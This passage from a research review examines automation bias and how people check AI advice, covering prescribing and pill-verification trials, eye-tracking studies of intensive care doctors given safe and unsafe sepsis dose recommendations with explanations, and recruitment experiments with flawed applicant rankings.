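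One possible reason is that experts look at more of the evidence. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes screen recordings of clinicians using an AI that predicted patients' risks. Senior clinicians looked through patients' past data and inspected individual readings more than junior clinicians did. The recordings covered nine seniors and only three juniors, so the difference could reflect the habits of one or two people.

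### How hard it is to check

To look up a medicine, a prescriber has to find the right page, read it and compare it with the patient's history. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, asked whether difficulties like these determine where automation bias occurs. They searched research from 1983 to 2015 and found 40 suitable studies. In all 40, people could have checked the aid and done the task without it. Lyell and Coiera rated how hard the aid's output was to verify in each task.

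When Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks, people were typically making a diagnosis, and the aid's output was hard to verify. But only six of the studies were about health care, and few compared people who had an aid with a group who didn't.

The review suggests reducing cognitive load as a remedy, which seems at odds with the finding that students who missed errors had reported less of it. Both could be true if people avoid a check because it looks demanding, and then feel little strain because they avoided it. In that case, a tool that made checking easier might help more than one that removed other work. The long lists in the prescribing experiment tested this only in a limited way, since they mainly added pages to check and did not make each page harder to read.

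Checking was very easy in an American trial by Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*. Thirty pharmacists compared a photo of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photo of the correct medicine, 100 times with an AI's help and 100 times without. The AI indicated whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. Half of the pharmacists also saw a chart of how certain it was. The researchers tracked the pharmacists' eye movements through webcams.

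The pharmacists looked at the original photos about as much with the AI as without it. They made an average of 4.44 fixations on the photo of the filled bottle without help, 4.33 with the simpler aid and 5.14 with the aid that displayed its uncertainty. They also looked at the AI's panels, so the original photos' share of all fixations fell even though the number did not, as with the students' reading time.

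The pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for a median of 1.30 seconds when the AI's advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. They may have noticed the conflict and looked again. But the wrong advice came from photos the AI had actually misidentified, and those photos may also have been harder for people to identify.

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions from the same trial. Without the AI, pharmacists accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly told them to reject such bottles, they accepted 86.2% if they could see its uncertainty and 81.2% if they could not. The false alarms may have caused extra errors even though the pharmacists were still looking at the evidence, but harder photos could also explain part of the drop.

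Approving the wrong pills is the more dangerous mistake. Lester and colleagues conclude that displaying uncertainty protected pharmacists when the AI made this mistake, because pharmacists correctly rejected 83.3% of these bottles with the uncertainty display and 76.7% with the simpler aid. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each group made 30 decisions, of which 25 and 23 were correct. That difference is too small to support the conclusion.

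### Advice from language models

Newer aids can comment on a whole patient record instead of flagging one medicine. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined such an aid in 16 Kenyan clinics, where staff could press a button to send a patient's notes to a language model. Doctors later reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 and judged that the model had given potentially harmful advice in 115, most often by recommending an unsuitable medicine.

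Staff appeared to have adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of those cases and partly in 42, together 58%. They changed their notes in response to the model in only 38% of all consultations. They evidently didn't follow everything it suggested, but they didn't reliably filter out the harmful parts. Harmful advice was often about a medicine, which is easy to add to a plan, while some of the good advice may have called for extra questions or tests. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, and the model also helped to reduce risks in the staff's own notes in 118 consultations. The records don't show whether anyone looked up a medicine before accepting or rejecting the advice.

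*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked staff at a Romanian hospital directly about checking. The 56 who used AI at least weekly to draft clinical documents said they checked, on average, 70% of the drafts line by line. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less (correlation of −0.31). Of the 56, 64% said they had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. People may overstate how carefully they check, and those who rarely check have fewer chances to find an error that would lower their trust.

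In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, several trainees said they worked in the opposite order, thinking of possible diagnoses first and then asking a language model whether they had missed any. This order protects a doctor from starting with the model's mistake, and the model can still suggest a diagnosis the doctor had not considered. But if the model's answer supports a wrong diagnosis or omits the right one, it gives the doctor no reason to reopen the patient's record, much as the students had no particular reason to look up a medicine without an alert.

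## Intensive care doctors and the explanations an AI system shows

The drug handbook in the prescribing experiment did not depend on the alert software, so students who opened it could discover that an alert was wrong. Many AI systems also display explanations of their own advice. A system that recommends a dose might list the measurements that most influenced the recommendation, or estimate how much the dose would improve the patient's chances. People can read or ignore these explanations, and designers hope that reading them will help people catch the AI's mistakes.

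*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that a doctor who gets unsafe advice will read the explanation, notice that it is flawed or doesn't fit the patient, and reject the advice. If explanations work this way, doctors should probably look at them more when the advice is unsafe. The researchers tracked the eyes of intensive care doctors to test this.

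### Sepsis doses with and without an explanation

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and it often causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, but nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient, and doctors with the same information prescribe very different amounts.

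A system called the AI Clinician learned from the records of about 17,000 patients to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the system sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results. For each group, it estimates which of 25 dose combinations would prevent the most deaths.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for patients described on a computer screen. In some cases the doctors also saw the AI's doses, either alone or with a list of the measurements that most influenced those doses. Compared with prescriptions based only on the patient's data, fluid doses differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour when doctors saw the AI's doses alone, and by 85 when they also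 saw the explanation. Vasopressor doses changed by the same amount with or without the explanation.

Doctors took about 79 seconds per case with the AI's doses alone and 83 seconds with an explanation as well, so they probably didn't study the explanation for long. Several commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense. The experiment did not include deliberately unsafe advice, so it couldn't show whether an explanation helps doctors reject a bad dose.

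In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using a similar system. Explanations generally raised their confidence in the AI, but the clinicians often "negotiated" with its advice, accepting one part and rejecting or delaying another. Every clinician worked first without the AI, then with its recommendation alone, and then with the explanations, so the rise in confidence could have come partly from getting used to the system.

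### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

The eye-tracking experiment took place in a hospital simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a large AI screen. An experimenter played the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis and chose doses for the next hour. The screen then displayed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations, and the doctor could change the prescription.

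The researchers had made up the AI's advice. It was safe for four of the patients and unsafe for two, and it was always safe for the first patient. Unsafe advice meant an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. The doctors had heard that the AI performed well on past patients' data but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

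*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors in the experiment. The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for only 19 of them. Both papers report the gaze of these 19 doctors, with slightly different rounding, so the gaze results count as evidence only once. In this table, the first four rows cover all 38 doctors and the last two cover the 19.

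| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the AI's dose if it were about to be given automatically | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (millilitres an hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kilogram a minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Fixations on the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Fixations on each explanation | 75 | 94 |

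Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (p = 0.002). Part of the increase may come from how the study was run. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse argued with the doctor about the advice. If the researchers counted fixations during that conversation, this would have raised the total number of fixations for unsafe advice.

The four explanations together seem to have received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, although Nagendran and colleagues write that almost all of the extra fixations fell on the recommendation. Their numbers for the explanations appear to be averages for each of the four, which have to be multiplied by four to get the total.

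The increase of 19 fixations per explanation was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that doctors ignored the explanations. A rough calculation from the reported margins of error gives a range from a slight fall to an increase of more than half. By their own power calculation, the researchers had too few doctors to detect a difference reliably. They say they can't tell whether their null results reflect a true lack of effect or a small sample, and that they particularly needed more senior doctors. Only 32% of the doctors with gaze data were senior, compared with 55% of the whole group.

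The design also gave doctors little reason to study the explanations more closely, because each patient's four explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The researchers chose this to keep the experiment simple, and they list it as a limitation. The experiment therefore tested whether unsafe advice leads doctors to look at the explanations, but not whether an explanation that exposed the mistake would have helped them.

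After the experiment, doctors gave the explanations an average usefulness rating of 3.2 out of 4. The ratings did not correlate with how much doctors had looked at the explanations for any of the four types, so each measure is evidently a poor guide to the other. Doctors rated one type, a description of the three past patients who had most influenced the AI, much lower than the rest, at 1.4. Yet they looked at it more, relative to its size, than at any other type. It contained a lot of text, so they may have needed longer to read it and still found it unhelpful.

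### Rejecting advice without looking back

Doctors could have investigated why the advice was unsafe by returning to the chart, the monitor or the patient. The 19 doctors did not look at these more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues conclude that the doctors made no visible attempt to "debug" the AI.

Yet the doctors would have stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. They could do this without looking back because they had examined the patient and chosen their own doses before seeing the advice, so an extreme recommendation would stand out. They made the comparison from memory, which an eye tracker can't record. A researcher who counted only what they looked at after the advice appeared would have missed most of their checking.

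Deciding on a dose before seeing the AI's may have made the doctors less likely to follow a wrong recommendation than they would be on a ward where the AI's dose is already on the screen when they arrive. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review, describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people judged whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Deciding first also has a risk, according to another study in the review, because an AI that agrees with a person's first impression can make them trust it too much later.

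The doctors also said whether they wanted a second opinion from a colleague. They wanted one in 40% of cases before they saw the AI's advice, and in 57% after unsafe advice. Junior doctors wanted one more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%). A colleague who examines the patient is a more independent source than the AI's explanation. But no colleague reviewed the cases, so nobody knows how many errors a second opinion would have caught.

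That matters for the paper's most prominent figure, that doctors rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations. The 92% includes about seven cases in which the doctor would not have stopped the dose but wanted a second opinion from a senior doctor. Festor and colleagues count these as rejections because they assume the senior doctor would most likely have rejected the dose. In about six other cases, the doctor neither stopped the unsafe dose nor asked for help.

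The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152. Many of these objections may have been reasonable, since "safe" only meant that the dose was not extreme, and doctors disagree widely about treatment. The objections also show that the doctors were willing to overrule the AI, which makes their high rejection rate for extreme doses less surprising.

Even so, a recommended dose could influence doctors who rejected it. After unsafe advice, they changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram a minute, eight times as much as after safe advice. Among the 19 doctors with gaze data, first prescriptions had typically differed from the group's average by only 0.04. Their final doses were still about 0.30 away from the unsafe recommendations, so the doctors had not come close to adopting the advice. Festor and colleagues found that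 the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to want a second opinion. Getting one would therefore matter more than the answers to the yes-or-no question about stopping the AI suggest.

Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept an unsafe recommendation. The nurse had three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about whether to stop one such recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, accepted a dose they had wanted to stop. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the AI's limitations could have prevented this, but they did not test one.

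### Why explanations often fail to expose errors

The simulated ward study does not clearly support the claim that explanations help people catch errors, but it is too small and limited to refute it. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias, published between 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations often make an AI system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate, and can strengthen misplaced trust when the advice is wrong.

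In one of these experiments, by Naiseh and colleagues, 41 people screened chemotherapy prescriptions with an AI's help. The researchers tried four types of explanation, and none significantly improved people's ability to spot incorrect recommendations. In another, by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps that showed which areas had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

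People may also treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no difference.

The review gives only limited evidence about whether people read explanations, because its studies mostly measured automation bias by how often people agreed with incorrect advice. Romeo and Conti also acknowledge that their search terms missed relevant studies, some of which they added from reference lists and their own files. Still, the studies they describe cover many tasks and types of explanation, so the generally disappointing results are unlikely to come from one badly designed display.

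*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that these failures occur because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI names the town where a scientist was born and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives the same town. Reading that sentence is enough to verify the answer. Now suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights several words of praise. The highlights may accurately show why the AI reached its answer, but a person still has to read the whole review to verify it, because the reviewer could have gone on to call the film terrible.

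An explanation can therefore describe the AI's reasoning accurately and still not show whether its diagnosis is right. It may reveal a gross mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But an AI can also be wrong for a plausible reason, and a doctor who spots a bad reason still has to work out the diagnosis from scratch, because the AI's answer may be right anyway.

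Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments, looking for cases in which a person with an AI's help did better than either the person or the AI alone. This happened in all five cases where they judged that the explanation made verification possible. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence without an explanation.

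The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the table supports their own theory. The sepsis study with 24 clinicians also appears to be one of the 21 failures. It could not have shown an improvement in accuracy because it had no correct doses to score decisions against.

### What the sepsis explanations let doctors check

An explanation can lead a person to evidence that could show the advice to be wrong, but reading the explanation does not itself verify the advice. Some of the explanations in the simulated ward only restated the AI's own assessment. One described how much better the AI rated its recommended dose than the alternatives, and another gave the AI's prediction of how the dose would change the patient's risk of death.

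The list of the five most influential measurements was a little more useful, because a doctor could compare it with the chart. If the AI had relied on a blood pressure of 60 and the monitor showed 90, the doctor would have found an error. But correct measurements would not prove that the dose was right. Similarly, the explanation in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* described why the AI had placed a patient in a particular group, but not why the recommended treatment was best for that group.

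The past patients came closest to independent evidence, because their treatments and outcomes were real. But the AI had selected them, and three cases are too few to establish which dose works best.

Fok and Weld describe a puzzle that shows why treatment advice is hard to verify. An AI marks one of three exits from a maze as the closest and draws the path to it. The path shows that the exit can be reached, but a person would need to see the shortest paths to all three exits to check that it is the closest. A dose recommendation is also a claim that one option is better than the others, but nobody can observe what the other doses would have done for the same patient. Doctors can often recognize an extreme dose as dangerous from general medical knowledge, as most did in the simulated ward, but a moderately worse dose would be much harder to notice.

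### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people catch more of an AI's mistakes when an explanation makes its answer easier to check. In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

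In small and medium mazes, people shown the highlighted path accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people without it. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, those shown the path accepted fewer. Solving such a maze alone takes a long time, but following a coloured line until it hits a wall is much quicker.

Written directions, such as "left, up, right", did not have this benefit. They contained the same information as the line, but people had to trace each step themselves, and these people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as those who received no explanation. So an explanation that lets people check an answer may do little good if the check is tedious.

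The researchers then made the mistake even more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The coloured path probably no longer counts as an explanation, because a system that could detect the crossing could also have rejected the path itself. Real AI systems usually can't mark their own mistakes so reliably.

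People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits and do not simply trust whatever comes with an explanation. They recorded which suggestions people accepted but not where people looked, so they could only infer that people were checking. That inference is fairly safe for the highlighted path, because it differed from the written directions only in how easy it was to follow.

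In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the system slowed them down by making them decide first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. Participants found these versions more demanding and liked them less. This result is compatible with the one on highlighted paths, because a highlighted path makes checking easier, while a forced delay makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forced delays also made people less willing to accept correct suggestions.

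### Sending readers back to the X-ray

Medical images rarely offer a conclusive check on an AI's advice. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tried directing people to the relevant evidence instead. They asked 56 people with clinical training, from medical students to senior doctors, whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each person read 24 images with advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong on six. Half of the participants could open a card that told them which part of the X-ray to inspect and which signs to look for. The card contained no diagnosis, heatmap or confidence score.

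When the AI was wrong, people who had the card available moved their eyes between the AI's advice and the X-ray an average of 8.5 times per image, compared with 6.0 for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3. The increase was smaller when the AI was right. Unlike the explanations in the simulated ward, the card apparently led people to look at independent evidence when they most needed it.

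Their decisions improved much less, if at all. People with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations and people without it rejected 51.2%, a difference of about nine decisions out of 168 in each group. Han and colleagues do not claim that the card improved diagnosis. The task had only two possible answers, so when the recommendation was wrong, both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing at random. The experimenters always paired the wrong advice with the same six X-rays, which may have been especially difficult.

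More movement between the advice and the image can also be a sign of confusion. People could read on the card that they should inspect the lower edge of the lung, but they still had to recognize what fluid looks like there. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes, where a highlighted path only helps someone who already knows that a valid path can't cross a wall.

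## Recruiters and an algorithm's ranking of applicants

Software that screens job applications often ranks the applicants and gives each one a score. A recruiter can invite the people at the top, or open the applications and judge whether the scores make sense. Mistakes at this stage are hard to discover later because nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

European law gives researchers a reason to measure this checking. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that select job applicants. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Check the box!* that people must actively assess and verify an algorithm's output rather than passively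 approve it.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in employment were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. At the end of 2026, recruiters are therefore subject to the privacy rule but not yet to the AI Act's oversight duty.

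### A ranking with planted mistakes

Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, 90% of them students, to act as recruiters. Each participant filled two vacancies, one for the head of a marketing department and one for the branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each vacancy, they had ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants and rank them.

The recruiters used a dashboard with three levels of detail. The first level listed the applicants with their ratings and a few keywords from their CVs. Clicking on an applicant opened the second level, which described the person's education, work experience and personality. It also had pages that compared the applicant with the job's requirements. The third level contained a transcript of a chatbot asking the applicant about their personality.

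The researchers planted three mistakes in the ratings for each vacancy. Two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement had ratings that were too high. Another had a rating that was too low, supposedly because the system had not recognized the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these mistakes only at the second level, not in the chatbot transcripts they opened from there.

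The experiment combined three sets of instructions with two ways of displaying the ratings, in a 3 × 2 design. Some participants saw one percentage for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings out of five for education, abilities and personality. All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that an AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group read that they were responsible for the decision, that privacy law required them to verify the ratings, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

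Kupfer and colleagues gauged what they called verification intensity by the time participants spent, the clicks they made and the pages they visited at each level. They then counted how many of the five best applicants each participant had chosen.

### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

Participants who checked more tended to make better selections. The correlation between the number of detailed second-level pages visited and the number of correct selections was 0.49 for the first vacancy and 0.34 for the second. For the chatbot transcripts, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.22. This pattern fits where the mistakes were planted, but as in the prescribing experiment, careful people may both open more pages and make better choices.

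The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. For the first vacancy, warned participants visited an average of 15.2 detailed second-level pages, compared with 8.3 for those who had only the basic description, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. For the second vacancy, warned participants spent 32 seconds on the transcripts, compared with 15 seconds for the other group. They also clicked more on the transcripts and visited more of them. These three differences ranged from 0.55 to 0.64 standard deviations. Warned participants had higher averages on 16 of the 18 indicators, but only these four differences were statistically significant.

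Both exceptions were in time spent on the main second-level pages. For the first vacancy, warned participants spent 121 seconds on these pages and the basic group spent 234. On the second and third levels combined, warned participants spent 231 seconds and the basic group spent 310. Warned participants opened more pages but spent less time on them. A researcher who had recorded only time might have concluded that the warning made people less careful.

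The warning did not significantly improve selections. On average, warned participants chose 4.39 of the five best applicants for each vacancy, while the basic group chose 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. These averages left little room for improvement. Also, for the second vacancy, checking increased most clearly in the transcripts, where the planted mistakes were not visible.

The experiment was also too small to reliably detect the expected benefit. If the correlation of 0.49 was entirely due to checking, visiting 0.67 standard deviations more pages would improve selections by about 0.33 standard deviations, or a quarter of one applicant. The actual difference for the first vacancy was 0.29 of an applicant. With about 30 people in each group, a difference of that size would usually not be statistically significant. The results are therefore only weak evidence against the idea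 that more checking leads to better choices.

Warned participants rated the quality of their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. Two of the four questions in this rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking them. The rating therefore partly measured checking, and the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that they were overconfident.

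The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on participants' selections or on their checking, as measured by records of what they opened. Yet participants who read it agreed more strongly that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible under the privacy law (3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 in the basic group). Making professional pilots accountable also had no significant effect.

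Both the warning and the reminder included an instruction to verify the ratings, so that instruction can't explain why only the warning made a difference. Students in Skitka's flight simulator also responded more to an explanation of how people go wrong than to being told that they must check. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that companies could also plant errors in their systems and point out the ones that users miss. They did not test this, but operators of the simulated life-support system checked more after experiencing a wrong diagnosis.

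The two ways of displaying the ratings made little difference. Participants who saw one percentage spent less time at the first level (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first vacancy), but otherwise their checking and selections did not differ significantly. Kupfer and colleagues nevertheless recommend less condensed ratings to reduce automation bias. Their results don't support this, since people may have spent less time on a single number because it is quicker to read than three.

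### How participants divided their attention

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, examined which applicants people viewed and in what order. Their data almost certainly come from the same experiment as the earlier paper, because the number of participants, their average age, the two vacancies, the planted mistakes and the software are identical, and the papers share most of their authors. The two papers should therefore count as one experiment, although Malin and colleagues cite the earlier one as previous research and describe their own results as different from it.

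The 93 participants made 186 selections. In 31 of these, they opened no applicant's page and relied on the first level. All 31 selections contained errors. Thirteen people selected applicants this way for both vacancies, and five did so only for the first. Under the standard that Kupfer and colleagues describe, these selections are the clearest failures of human review.

In the other 155 selections, some participants looked at all the applicants about equally often, while others returned repeatedly to a few. Participants who spread their views more evenly across applicants made better selections (p = 0.004). Malin and colleagues estimate that a little over a quarter of this relationship is explained by even searchers also opening more second-level pages.

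Malin and colleagues measured how much the number of views varied between applicants. This measure does not distinguish someone who neglects some applicants from someone who reads about all ten and then goes back to compare two close candidates. The second person searches more carefully than someone who glances at each applicant once, but has a less even record.

The warning also looks better in their analysis. In the 155 selections with some search, the share of correct choices was 5.4 percentage points higher among warned participants, again about a quarter of an applicant. The difference was statistically significant, but it shrank and lost significance when the researchers accounted for how many second-level pages people had viewed, as one would expect if the warning worked by making people check more. However, the researchers left out everyone who had not searched, and they seem to have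 treated two selections by one person as independent, which makes chance differences look more convincing than they are.

Participants paid the most attention to the top-ranked applicant. For the first vacancy, 36 participants looked at this applicant more than at any other, and for the second, 20 did. If participants had spread their attention evenly, the figure would have been about eight. Malin and colleagues attribute this to status quo bias, a preference for whatever option is already in place.

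The ranking may not fully explain the attention the top applicant received. The dashboard listed applicants in rank order, and people often start at the top of a list however it is ordered. Participants probably also learned how the pages worked by exploring the first application they opened, which could explain why the top applicant attracted less attention the second time. Malin and colleagues recommend showing applicants in random order. Testing a random order would have shown how much of the attention was due to position alone.

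This experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the dashboard reduced checking. Without ratings, participants would have had only a few keywords at the first level, and probably few would have chosen five people without opening a page. The ratings may have let participants skip the pages. An unaided group would also have shown whether the flawed ratings did more harm than good. If people working without them had chosen fewer than four of the five best applicants, the dashboard would have been useful despite its mistakes.

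### Better and worse algorithms

In his 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked whether a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions because people make less effort when they use it. His 181 participants were professional recruiters, and the study included an unaided group.

His mathematical model shows how this could happen. A person sees an algorithm's assessment of a candidate and can either follow it or make the effort to check, which always reveals the right answer. If the person considers that effort as bad as a 10% risk of being wrong, they check whenever the risk is above 10% and otherwise follow the algorithm. A person with a useless algorithm always checks, and a person with a perfect one never does, so both are always right. With an algorithm between these extremes, the person sometimes follows a confident assessment that is wrong. Improving a poor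 algorithm can therefore make the final decisions worse, even though the person chooses sensibly when to check.

Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job on the applicants' mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew their real scores. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application. They had either no algorithm or one that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate it was. They judged the first 12 applications, four without help and eight with their algorithm, and learned after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 applications, which were judged without feedback, and include only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

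Dell'Acqua measured effort by the seconds and clicks recruiters spent on each application. Each figure for a group with an algorithm is the average for recruiters without one plus his estimated difference for that group.

| | No algorithm | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Almost 100% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
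| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The 75% algorithm made recruiters spend ten seconds longer on each application than they did with no algorithm. They spent about as long with the 85% algorithm as with none, so the better algorithm did not measurably reduce their effort, contrary to what the paper's title suggests.

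The number of clicks did not differ significantly between the groups, so the recruiters seem to have opened about the same amount of information. Even those who knew that their algorithm was almost always right made about eight clicks per application. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm may have spent the extra ten seconds reading more closely or deciding what to do when they disagreed with it. Recruiters with the strongest algorithm were 85% accurate, while the algorithm alone was almost 100% accurate, so they could have done better by not checking at all.

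Whether the better algorithm led to worse decisions depends on the measure. The share of correct decisions was almost the same with the 85% and the 75% algorithm (p = 0.52). The difference was larger on a scale that gave more credit for confidence in a right decision and less for confidence in a wrong one (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later summary from Dell'Acqua's institute, the HBS AI Institute, still cites the 2022 version. It says recruiters with the weaker algorithm outperformed the others, but doesn't mention that this depends on the confidence scale.

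Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the 85%-accurate algorithm would have done about ten percentage points better on its own than with the recruiters. This makes the model hard to apply to this task, because in the model checking always gives the right answer, while recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. When people are less accurate than the algorithm, extra effort can lead them to overrule correct advice.

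Collins also notes that the descriptions of the algorithms differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the 85% algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% algorithm had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The wording could have changed how long they spent. Collins expects that the difference in the recruiters' accuracy would disappear if someone repeated the experiment, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to remain.

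Recruiters followed about 74% of the 85%-accurate algorithm's recommendations but only 53% of the weaker one's. To reject that many of the weaker algorithm's recommendations and still be right 75% of the time, they would have had to catch about 95% of its mistakes. That seems unlikely given how difficult they found the task without help, so the 53% figure may not reliably show how often they overruled the algorithm.

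Dell'Acqua writes that recruiters with the weaker algorithm learned to work with it better over time. But their lead in accuracy over unaided recruiters barely changed, from 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the main task to 3.1 in the second. Their extra time fell from 12.5 to 7.8 seconds, so they may have become faster without becoming less accurate. He also attributes the effects mainly to experienced recruiters. Those who had previously used AI advice in recruiting took 16 extra seconds with the weaker algorithm, compared with 7 for the rest. Only 47 recruiters had such experience, and they were divided among four groups, so this difference is uncertain.

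### A ranking before or after the applications

Recruiters can see an algorithm's ranking before they look at the applicants or after they make an initial choice. In *Changing the means of managerial work*, Langer, König and Busch (2020) tested both timings and included a third group that had no ranking. The 122 participants, mostly students, chose a sales manager from six applicants in each of five rounds. They could listen to a recording of about a minute from each applicant. The ranking sorted the six into good, medium and poor matches for the job, and it was always right.

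Langer and colleagues expected people who saw the ranking first to decide faster, but the three groups did not differ significantly in speed. Participants averaged about seven to eight minutes in the first round and about four and a half in the last. Listening to all six recordings in full would have taken around six minutes, so by the last round many people in every group must have skipped some recordings or stopped them early.

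The total time doesn't show which recordings people skipped. Those who saw the ranking first may have concentrated on the good matches, while those without it may have stopped listening to anyone who made a poor first impression. The two groups could then have taken equally long but looked at quite different evidence. Unlike the dashboard experiment, Langer and colleagues' study had an unaided group, but it lacked that experiment's record of which applicants people had examined.

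The groups' choices did not differ significantly either, because the task soon became easy and almost everyone chose a good match in the last two rounds. Participants who saw the ranking after making an initial choice were 0.46 standard deviations more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select staff grew faster. This may be because the ranking matched their initial choice 84% of the time, which they could take as a sign that they had done well. A ranking with mistakes would sometimes have conflicted with a good choice, and might have made people less satisfied with that choice or led them to change it.

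The experiment doesn't show whether seeing the ranking later would help people catch its errors, because the ranking was never wrong. The experiment in which people judged a defendant's guilt suggests that it might, since those who formed their own view first were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

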